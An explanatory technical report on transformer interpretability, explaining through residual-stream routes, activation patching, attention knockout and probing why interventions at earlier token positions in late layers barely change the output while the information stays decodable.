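# Why late-layer interventions can barely change a transformer's output while the information is still there

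## What does a transformer do at each token position, and what is an intervention?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers test which vectors matter for an answer by overwriting one partway through the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

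Suppose an experimenter gives a model the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at some layer, replaces the vector at "Italy" with the one the same model computes at "France" in a second prompt. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found that the model answers "Paris" if the swap happens in an early layer but still answers "Rome" if it happens in a late one. Yet a simple classifier can often still identify the country from the late vector. Explaining this requires knowing what the network computes at each token and what the experimenter changes.

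### The grid of states

The models in this report are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict what follows. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture, used in GPT, Gemini and Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The experiments mostly use open models, such as GPT-2 or Llama 2, whose internal vectors anyone can inspect and alter.

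*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents the computation as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell holds one vector, called the state. The state at position $t$ after layer $l$ is written $h_t^l$, where $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ and $l$ from 1 to $L$. An extra column before the first layer holds the embeddings $h_t^0$, which are learned vectors for the tokens (GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence). A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore gives 330 states, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

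A layer adds two vectors to each state:

$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

Here $a_t^l$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m_t^l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. In most models the MLP takes $h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l$ as input, but in some, such as GPT-J, it runs in parallel with attention and takes $h_t^{l-1}$. This difference doesn't affect the argument.

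Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, so the state after layer $l$ equals the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to $l$ have written at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which layers communicate. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. Whatever one layer writes persists until another layer writes something that cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

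The MLP works on one position at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, applies the same feed-forward network to every position separately, so the MLP at "Italy" receives only the state at "Italy". Normalisation, which rescales a state to a standard size, also works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original transformer normalised after each component, whereas modern models normalise before it. Most papers leave normalisation out of their formulas, as does the layer equation above.

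After the last layer the model normalises the state at the final position once more, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one raw score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_T^L)\big)$$

This formula uses only one of the 330 states. The model can apply the same readout at earlier positions, but those readouts predict tokens that the prompt already contains. Each new token the model produces is added to the end of the sequence, which moves the final position forward by one.

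A state at "Italy" can thus affect the next token only if attention carries its content to the final position, because the MLP and normalisation cannot. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) identifies attention as the only module that moves information between positions.

In this report, intervening "at layer $l$" means changing $h_t^l$, the state after layer $l$ has finished, so the first component this can affect is the attention of layer $l+1$. Some papers number their layers from 0, so their layer numbers may differ by one from those used here.

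### How an attention head reads a state

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head at position $t$ computes a query from the state at $t$, which amounts to a description of what the head is looking for. From the state at each available position $s$ it computes a key, to match against the query, and a value, the content it will pass on if the match is good. The better the match, the larger the weight on that position's value. The head adds up the weighted values, and an output matrix converts the sum into a vector that the layer can add to the stream at $t$. As a formula:

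$$\mathrm{head}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W_O W_V h_s^{l-1}, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \operatorname*{softmax}_{s \le t}\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t^{l-1}) \cdot (W_K h_s^{l-1})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Each head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, $d_k$ is the dimension of its query and key vectors, and $a_t^l$ is the sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer. Suppose a head at the final position can attend to three tokens, with a score of 2 for "Italy" and 0 for the other two. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the head's output at the final position comes from the state at "Italy".

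An attention read adds the head's output to the stream at $t$ without changing the state it reads at $s$. The head therefore copies information, though papers often describe this as "moving" it. The copy is partial, since a head's values (commonly 64 or 128 numbers, according to Elhage and colleagues) are much shorter than the full state. A head in layer $l$ reads $h_s^{l-1}$, so later changes at $s$ can reach the final position only through another read in a later layer.

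Elhage and colleagues stress that where attention reads from is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine where it reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Replacing the state at "Italy" changes both its key and its value, so it may change how much the final position attends to that token and what it receives from it.

The restriction $s \le t$ in the sums is the causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. Information therefore moves only from earlier positions to later ones. At every layer, the state at "capital" is the same whether the next words are "of Italy" or "of France". When a name spans several tokens, only the last of them can attend to the whole name, which is why Geva and colleagues look at the last token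 of the subject for the information the model has computed about it. We call the earlier position where the information in question is first represented the source position, and it will usually be this token.

Information can also reach the final position through several attention reads in sequence. For example, the question mark's position may read from the position of "Italy" in one layer, and the final position may read from the question mark's position in a later layer. A route is any chain of attention reads and residual additions from a given state to $h_T^L$.

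### Ways of changing a state

An intervention changes a value computed inside the network during a single run, without changing the trained weights. The model then computes the output of every downstream component using the changed value. Replacing $h_t^l$ therefore also affects the later states at position $t$, because each is a sum that starts from $h_t^l$.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from a run on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs. In the first, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its internal vectors. The second run uses a corrupted prompt that leads to another answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one vector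 with its clean counterpart. If the model now answers "Paris", that vector carried the information needed for the answer. This example corrupts the prompt by exchanging the key word, but Meng and colleagues instead keep the original sentence and add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend exchanging words because they suspect that noise puts the network in conditions that ordinary text never produces. An exchange requires the two prompts to line up token by token, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz pair countries whose names have the same number of tokens.

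Patching also works in reverse, by inserting a corrupted state into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Denoising, which puts a clean state into a corrupted run, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising, the reverse, tests whether the original state was necessary. If the model holds the same fact in two places and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, although restoring either would bring the answer back. If it needs two pieces of information together, restoring one alone achieves nothing, but corrupting either does damage. With the Italian question as the clean prompt, the swap from the opening is noising, though the inserted state also points to a specific wrong answer.

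The experimenter can choose how much to replace. Patching $h_t^l$ overwrites everything accumulated at that position, while patching a single $m_t^l$ or the output of one head overwrites one contribution and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. A clean $h_t^{15}$ placed in a corrupted run includes what all fifteen layers below added.

Ablation removes a state's content without supplying a meaningful alternative. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the average state over many texts, or random numbers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz scale their random vectors to match the original's magnitude. Ablation is less selective than patching. A state at "Italy" reflects that the text is English, that the word follows "capital of", and that the country is Italy, and zeroing it destroys all of this. Patching from the question about France changes the country but leaves the language and the rest of the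 sentence the same, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations. A trained network may also never produce a state of all zeros in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, treats zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction.

Attention knockout blocks one position from reading another instead of editing their states. Geva and colleagues extend the causal mask by setting the attention score between a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of a chosen layer, so that the later position receives nothing from the earlier one in that layer. The softmax then spreads the freed weight over the remaining positions. They point out that patching shows where critical information is located, whereas knockout shows where it travels. Blocking the final position from reading "Italy" removes only the direct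 path, so information about the country may still reach it through a token in between.

With a steering vector, the experimenter adds something to the state and keeps what was there:

$$h_t^l \leftarrow h_t^l + c\,v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction in which to push the output, for example towards a more positive tone, and the number $c$ sets the strength of the push. A common way to obtain $v$ is to subtract the average state over one set of texts from the average over a contrasting set. Some experimenters add the vector at one position, and others add it at every position. Adding it at every position also changes the final one, so it is hard to tell from those results how much the earlier positions contribute.

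### Measuring the effect

The causal effect of an intervention is the change it makes in the output. The simplest of several measures is the change in the probability of the right answer. Meng and colleagues define the total effect as the probability of the answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. They define the indirect effect of a state as how much that probability rises in the corrupted run when they restore only that state to its clean value.

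Probabilities respond exponentially to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another ("Rome" minus "Paris"). Apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of $h_T^L$, so each addition to the residual stream at the final position contributes separately to the difference. However, the difference can also rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, with no gain for the right one.

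To compare prompts and models, Zhang and Nanda convert the logit difference (LD) into a share of the effect restored:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run gives +4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run +2, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 units of difference, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference.

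Accuracy, the share of prompts the model answers correctly, is a coarser measure because it changes only when one answer overtakes another. In the opening example, "no effect" means that the answer remained "Rome", though the logits may have changed somewhat.

### Reading a state without changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that takes a state as input and predicts some property of the text. To build one for countries, a researcher would collect the states at the country's name after layer $l$ from many prompts, label each with its country, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the held-out states, the country is decodable from $h_t^l$. The language model only supplies the states, and probing doesn't change its output.

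Probes and interventions therefore measure different things. A probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract. The model uses that information only if a later component reads it and the result reaches $h_T^L$, and a probe tests neither condition. An intervention measures use, so a null result is not evidence that the information is gone. Use also depends on the layer. Heads in layer 15 may have read the country from the state at "Italy" and copied it to a later position, and the same information may still be in the stream at "Italy" at layer 30, where no remaining component reads it. A probe would succeed at both layers, but a patch would change the answer only if the new content could still reach the final position.

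## Why does a state at an earlier position lose its routes to the output with depth?

After the last layer, the state at an earlier position has no effect on the next token. The model computes its prediction from $h_T^L$ alone, so for $t < T$ the state $h_t^L$ could matter only if attention carried it to the final position, and no attention remains. The heads of layer $L$ are the last in the network, and they read the states as they stood after layer $L-1$. For every earlier position $t$ and every change $d$, however large,

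$$h_t^L \leftarrow h_t^L + d \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta h_T^L = 0.$$

Replacing the last state at "Italy" with the one for France, with zeros or with noise leaves every logit at the final position exactly the same. This follows from the architecture, so it holds for any weights and any prompt. *TokenGate* (2026) describes how text-generation software stores the keys and values that every layer computes for every prompt token, and how each new token attends to that store. No layer computes a key or a value from a token's last state, $h_t^L$, so that state cannot affect tokens generated later either.

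One layer earlier, $h_t^{L-1}$ can affect the prediction only through attention in layer $L$, whose heads compute a key and a value from it that the final position can attend to. Everything else layer $L$ computes at position $t$, including its MLP output, goes into $h_t^L$, which the prediction does not use. The same reasoning applies at each lower layer, so $h_t^l$ can affect the next token only through attention in layers $l+1$ to $L$.

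### Counting the routes

For a very small change, the chain rule gives the effect as a sum over routes. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, write this sum for a change to a token's embedding. Starting it at layer $l$ instead gives

$$\frac{\partial h_T^L}{\partial h_t^l} = \sum_{t \,\le\, p_{l+1} \,\le\, \dots \,\le\, p_{L-1} \,\le\, T} \frac{\partial h_T^L}{\partial h_{p_{L-1}}^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{p_{l+1}}^{l+1}}{\partial h_t^l}.$$

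Each term follows one sequence of positions. At every layer the change either stays where it is, through the residual stream, or jumps to a later position, through attention. It can never go back, because of the causal mask. If $n = L - l$ layers remain and the final position lies $m = T - t$ tokens further on, the number of such sequences is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{m}.$$

Take a source position five tokens before the end of a prompt, in a 32-layer model. Its embedding has 376,992 routes to the final state. After layer 16 the state at that position has 15,504, after layer 28 it has 56, after layer 30 it has 6, and after layer 31 it has 1. After layer 32 it has none. (This treats all the heads of a layer as one connection.)

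The number of routes can only go down with depth, since every route from $h_t^{l+1}$ is also the rest of a route from $h_t^l$. But this number doesn't measure the size of the effect, because most routes pass through attention weights close to zero, and a single strong read can outweigh thousands of weak ones. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that an input token's influence on the final state is at most a constant times the sum, over all routes, of the product of the attention weights along each route, with an extra term at each layer for staying at the same position. Their proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the input and that the normalisation is constant.

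### The direct effect of a change

A simpler formula keeps only the routes with one attention read from $t$ to $T$. Suppose an experimenter adds $d$ to $h_t^l$. Because later layers add to the stream, $d$ is still part of the state at $t$ when layer $k$ reads it, for every $k > l$. Each head in that layer then adds $W_O W_V d$, scaled by its attention weight from $T$ to $t$, to the stream at the final position, where it remains until the end. With $i$ numbering the heads of a layer, the total is

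$$\Delta h_T^L \approx \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \sum_{i} \alpha_{T,t}^{k,i}\, W_O^{k,i} W_V^{k,i}\, d.$$

This holds the attention weights fixed and ignores normalisation. The effect on a logit difference is then the dot product of the sum with the difference between the two answers' rows in the unembedding matrix.

Holding attention weights fixed is a standard technique. Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with the weights fixed at those values. In a one-layer model without MLPs, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so each contribution is easy to separate.

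A layer can contribute much only if a head attends from the final position to $t$ and that head's value and output matrices pass on the part of the state that changed. A head may give "Italy" an attention weight of 0.9 and still transmit nothing about the country if its value matrix extracts only the fact that the word is a noun. As $l$ rises, the sum loses one layer's terms at a time, and at $l = L$ it is empty, which agrees with the exact result.

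### What the formula leaves out

**Changed keys.** A new state at $t$ also has a new key, which can change the attention weight. For a single head, the result is easy to write down exactly. Let $v$ be what the head would copy from $t$ with full weight, and $u$ the weighted average of what it would copy from all other positions. If the change turns $v$ into $v'$ and the attention weight $\alpha$ into $\alpha'$, while the query and the other states stay the same, the head's output changes by

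$$\alpha'(v' - u) - \alpha(v - u).$$

With $\alpha' = \alpha$ this reduces to the term in the formula above. But if the change lowers the attention score from 2 to 0 and leaves the value the same, with two other positions at score 0, the weight falls from 0.79 to 0.33. If $v$ adds 1 unit of logit difference at full weight and $u$ adds none, the head's contribution drops by 0.45, while the formula predicts no change.

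Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models, depend on keys in this way. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later ends in "Harry". An early head has written into the state at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry". At the end of the text, an induction head's query matches the key carrying that mark, so the head attends to "Potter" and copies it as the prediction. Erasing the mark leaves "Potter" in the state, but the head no longer attends to it.

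A different kind of experiment shows that keys also matter in the late layers of larger models. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) speeds up the processing of long prompts by running only the lower layers in full for most prompt tokens. A linear map then predicts the state that each later layer would have received, and the layer uses this prediction only to compute keys and values (or, in some models, to update a recurrent memory). To locate the errors this approximation introduces, Johnston and Smith swapped in the exact keys, then the exact values, then both, and measured how much of the error disappeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors came from the keys, and half of that error came from the keys' scale. In Qwen3-8B, correcting only the keys or only the values was not enough.

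The true gradient also passes through the softmax, so it includes the keys, but it can still miss large effects. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in the state to estimate the effect of a patch without running the patched model. *AtP* (2024) shows that the estimate can miss large effects where attention is saturated. If the score for "Italy" is 10 and the other two are 0, the weight on "Italy" is 0.9999 and small changes in the score barely move it. A linear estimate from the gradient is that lowering the score to 0 reduces the weight by about 0.001, but the weight actually falls to 0.33. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error in such estimates comes from the second-order term, the curvature along the direction of the change. Replacing a whole state is a large change, so a first-order formula is better for working out which layers can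 contribute than for predicting how far the answer will move.

The exact expression for one head also implies that the head's output hardly changes if the final position gives $t$ little weight both before and after the change and the values stay of ordinary size. Johnston and Smith use the corresponding bound to decide which prompt tokens to compute in full. *UniPrefill* (2026) goes further and treats a token as negligible when the final position's attention to it is close to zero, though in practice it averages attention over the last several positions.

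The state at $t$ can affect the output even when the final position attends little to it, because a token in between may have attended to $t$ and passed its content on. Elhage and colleagues call two heads that act in sequence a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and the content passes through both heads' value and output matrices. They found that all such pairs together contributed little in a small two-layer model, but suspect that they matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

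In the earlier example, the direct formula covers only 16 of the 15,504 sequences of positions available after layer 16. After layer 31, it covers the only sequence left, because a relay needs reads in two different layers and only one layer remains.

**Later MLPs.** A later MLP at $t$ receives the changed state and may respond to it. Suppose that MLPs in layers 6 to 10 add facts about Italy to the state at "Italy", and a head in layer 20 copies the capital from there. After a patch at layer 5, those MLPs add facts about France instead, and the head copies "Paris". The head may not respond to the original change $d$, which only distinguished the two countries' names. The formula would then predict almost no effect for a patch that changes the answer. MLPs at the final position can also amplify, suppress or transform the change that arrives, and so can later heads there, because the change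 alters their queries.

None of these omissions adds another way out of position $t$, because a change has to leave $t$ through an attention read in layers $l+1$ to $L$, whether it acts through keys, relays or MLPs.

### A toy model with two positions

A minimal example has four layers, an earlier position A and a final position B. A holds a number $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the prompt. B starts at 0 and reads A with weight 0.9 at layer 3 and weight 0.1 at layer 4. The logit difference is 10 times the total B has received. There are no MLPs and no normalisation, the weights never change, and neither position erases anything.

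With $s = +1$, B receives $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ and the output is $+10$. If we flip A's sign after layer 0 (the embedding), 1 or 2, neither read has happened, so B receives $-0.9 - 0.1 = -1$ and the output is $-10$. If we flip it after layer 3, B has already received $+0.9$ and only the second read uses the new value, so B ends up with $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the output is $+8$. If we flip it after layer 4, nothing reads A again and the output stays at $+10$.

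The same experiment at B replaces B's state with its state from a prompt where $s = -1$. Up to layer 2, B is empty in both runs, so the patch does nothing. After layer 3, the patch inserts $-0.9$ and the remaining read adds $+0.1$, so the output is $-8$. After layer 4, the patch inserts the complete result, $-1$.

| Intervention after layer | Output after swapping A's sign | Output after patching B | Accuracy of a probe for $s$ on A |
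|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | +10 | 100% |
| 1 | −10 | +10 | 100% |
| 2 | −10 | +10 | 100% |
| 3 | +8 | −8 | 100% |
| 4 | +10 | −10 | 100% |

The probe, trained on A's state in ordinary runs, reads the number correctly on every prompt at every depth. But the number in A's state hardly affects the output at layer 3, and has no effect from layer 4 on.

The direct formula is exact in this model. Swapping the sign of $+1$ changes it by $d = -2$, so the output moves by $-20$ times the weight of the reads still to come. That weight is 1 for swaps up to layer 2, 0.1 after layer 3, and 0 from then on. A swap after layer 3 still moves the logit difference by 2 units, but it wouldn't show up in accuracy, because the answer flips only for swaps up to layer 2.

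At every layer, the shifts from the two patches add up to 20 units. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves part of this for transformers in general. If two prompts have the same length, replacing one prompt's states at all positions of a layer with the other's changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt. This is true at every depth, so the total effect of the prompt stays the same while its position changes. When both prompts end in the same word, the embedding at the final position carries none of the effect, and after the last layer the state there carries all of it. Only experiments can establish the layers at which a given model makes this transfer, and the next section describes them.

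It is less certain that the total divides exactly between positions, because real networks are not linear. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of separate parts add up only to first order. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads pairs of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. A layer-2 patch at just one of these two words produces roughly half the shift that comes from patching every position.

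A relay can also leave a gap between the two profiles. Suppose a position C between A and B reads A at layer 2, and B reads only C, at layer 4. Swapping A's sign then has its full effect after layers 0 and 1 and none from layer 2 on, while patching B has no effect until after layer 4. An experimenter who tested only A and B would find no effect at either position after layers 2 and 3, because the number that decides the answer is at C.

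### Why the effect need not fall smoothly

In the toy model, the effect of A stays constant for three layers, drops by 90% and then disappears. For the effect to decline gradually, the final position would have to read A a little in every layer, and trained heads often don't behave that way. Many add almost nothing most of the time. Barbero and colleagues (2025) report that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. One such head they examined in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The value at the first token is small, so the head adds very little when it attends there.

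If only a few heads read the source position, the effect of changing that position should drop at those heads' layers and stay level between them. The layers where it drops can differ between prompts because each head's attention weights depend on the text. The average effect over many prompts will then fall more smoothly than the effect on any single prompt.

The effect of a patch can even grow with depth. Suppose B reads A at layers 2 and 3, and the first head reverses the sign as it copies, so that B receives $-0.5s$ and then $+1.5s$. With $s = +1$ the output is again $+10$, and swapping A's sign after layer 0 or 1 gives $-10$. Swapping it after layer 2 gives $-20$, because the first read has already delivered $-0.5$, which now adds to the second read's $-1.5$ instead of offsetting it. A later patch can therefore have a larger effect than an earlier one if it comes too late to change a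 component that would have worked against it. The set of routes is sure to shrink with depth, but the size of the measured effect depends on how the remaining contributions combine and on the normalisation and growth of the states, which a later section covers.

### Why the information stays where it was

Changing the state at an earlier position after the last layer provably has no effect on the output at later positions. The information strongly tends to remain readable in that state, for several reasons, though a model could in principle be built where it doesn't.

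Attention copies the country without removing it from the state at "Italy", and whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggest that two kinds of components may erase information this way. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights, and some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and write back a negated copy of what they read. They expect erasing to be useful because many more neurons and heads write to the residual stream than it has dimensions.

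*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives a rough measure of when erasure happens. For Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, it compares the direction of each layer's addition with the direction of the stream it was added to. Opposite directions suggest erasing and matching ones suggest strengthening. Apart from the first few layers, the first half of the network mostly erased. Around the middle this switched abruptly, and the later layers mostly strengthened what was there. If that holds for a particular fact, the fact is most at risk of being erased in the first half of the network. Csordás and colleagues caution that, because the measure concerns the state as a whole, it may miss a layer that erases one feature while adding another.

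Training also gives the model little reason to remove information it no longer uses. The state at "Italy" must predict the token after "Italy". In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tracked the shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one by finding the vocabulary item closest to each state. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the state at "musical" in an article about the Fourier transform decoded to "musical" up to layer 20. From layer 21 on, it decoded to "instrument", the model's prediction for the next word. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, states moved from the current token towards the next one at around layer 17.

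The late layers at an earlier position therefore mostly compute that position's own prediction. Information about the current token may still be present, because their method returns only the nearest word, and a trained probe may recover much else from the same vector.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, study how much a state also serves later positions. In ordinary training, a state receives a gradient from the prediction error at its own position and from the errors at all later positions that can read it. The gradient from later positions is again a sum over routes, and it runs backwards along the same routes by which a change to the state would affect later outputs, so it also disappears at the last layer. After the last layer at which later positions read a state, erasing the country from it would not improve their predictions.

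Wu and colleagues then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without the training signal from later positions, so that no state could learn to be useful to others. Its prediction loss was 3.40, against 3.28 for the ordinary model and 5.33 for one that could not read earlier positions at all. The restricted model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. In a model of this size, later tokens mostly copy information that the earlier position computed for its own prediction and may well keep using after the copy. The restriction hurt performance more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

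Old content left in the residual stream could still interfere with a model's next prediction, and Lys and colleagues suspect that it does. They trained GPT-2-style models of 150 million parameters with a learned gate that weakens the residual stream at selected layers. Scores on four benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. These small gains suggest that keeping the old content does little harm, at least in models of this size, and that training exerts only weak pressure to remove it.

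Wu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The correct output was the current number at some positions and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers at others. The model learned to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ in its first layer, although the output at $n$ never requires it, and later positions collected these values in the second layer. After that, the state at $n$ can affect only the output at $n$, which doesn't depend on the sine. A linear probe could still recover the sine from that state.

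## How does a fact get from the subject's position to the final position?

The architecture guarantees that, after the last layer, the state at the subject's name can't affect the next token. How much earlier its effect fades depends on which layers contain the trained heads that read the name. Researchers have looked for those layers by testing models on simple facts. Causal tracing restores clean states in a corrupted run to see which of them recover the answer. Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions to see whether the answer depends on it.

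### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They kept only statements the model completed correctly, and its average probability for the right answer was 27.0%. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cut this to 8.5%. They then restored the noise-free state at one position and layer at a time, trying every combination.

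The average total effect, the probability lost to the noise, was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at either of two sites recovered much of it. One site is the final position in the late layers, where recovery is expected because restoring $h_T^L$ brings back the clean prediction exactly. The other is the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the state at layer 15 there (counting from 0) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss, though the paper's appendix gives a lower figure for this site, a rise to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points. The best layer varies between prompts, and choosing the best state at that token for each prompt raised the average probability to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points.

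Restoring the subject's state much earlier or much later recovers less. In the first layers, the other tokens of the name are still noisy, and the name's last token has not yet collected a clean version of the whole name from them. By the late layers, heads at the final position have already read the noisy subject, and what they copied stays in that position's residual stream. A clean state inserted at the subject after layer 40 can affect only the few reads that remain. Similarly, changing A in the toy model moved the output very little once B had made its main read.

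Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring a single output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last word of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability by 8 points, to 16.5%. This is the most direct evidence of the transfer that tracing provides, but the restored outputs contain everything that attention wrote in those layers, including information from other words.

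In another variant, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the subject but froze the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. A clean state in a low layer therefore helps mainly because the MLPs above it can process a clean name. In higher layers, the state already contains what those MLPs added, and later layers only have to read it.

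*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found the same transition in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, where freezing the MLPs made much less difference after layer 8. It identified the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 as the ones that add the fact to the subject's residual stream, where attention at the last token later reads it.

The source position can be earlier than the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive states for "Windows Media Player" were at "Windows", and that the last word of "Mitsubishi Electric" was not decisive. A patch at "Player" could fail at any layer because the answer depends on information from another token. An experimenter has to find the source position before interpreting a weak effect at a late layer.

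### Blocking the reads

Geva and colleagues looked for the transfer directly by blocking the final position from reading other positions. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 queries and GPT-J on 1,199, again using only queries the models answered correctly. For example, the answer to "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". They blocked reads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, moved the window up through the network, and recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

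Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. The final position thus receives information about the relation before information about the subject. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

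Part of the 60% drop occurs because many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the first token. Blocking the first token damages the prediction whatever that token is, probably because so many heads attend to it by default. When Geva and colleagues always left the first token readable, the largest drop for the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation tokens anywhere in layers 5 to 20 shrank even more, from about 20% to less than 5%. The effects for subject and relation still peaked at different layers, so the correction changes the estimated size of the two transfers more than their order.

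In another test, on GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from reading all but one token of the subject's name. The prediction usually survived when the unblocked token was the last one, and typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability otherwise. This agrees with tracing, which located the early site at the same token.

Knockout can also miss a direct transfer that happens before the blocked layers. If the final position has already read the subject in layer 15, blocking reads from layer 25 onwards doesn't remove what it copied. Geva and colleagues acknowledge such leakage and block several layers at once to reduce it. They add that a read is still critical if blocking it damages the answer, even if some information gets through another way. That justifies their reading of large drops, but a small drop still isn't good evidence that nothing passed. When they blocked reads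 from the relation tokens in only one layer of GPT-2 XL at a time, the answer's probability hardly changed at any layer, even though blocking a wider window of layers had shown that the model needs those reads.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Geva and colleagues combine these results with an analysis of what the states contain to describe recall in three steps. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the state at the last subject token. Information about the relation reaches the final position. Heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract one matching attribute from the subject's state.

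To study enrichment, they applied the model's output projection to the state at the last subject token, as if it were a final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words and word fragments, they then measured the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which they call the attributes rate. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The rate is much lower for the average embedding of a subject's tokens, at 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

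Most of the enrichment comes from MLPs. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. To test whether the answer depends on the enriched state, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers a copy of the subject's state from an early layer instead. Successful extractions fell by up to half. Using early copies of the other tokens' states reduced extractions less, which suggests that those states are ready to be read almost from the start.

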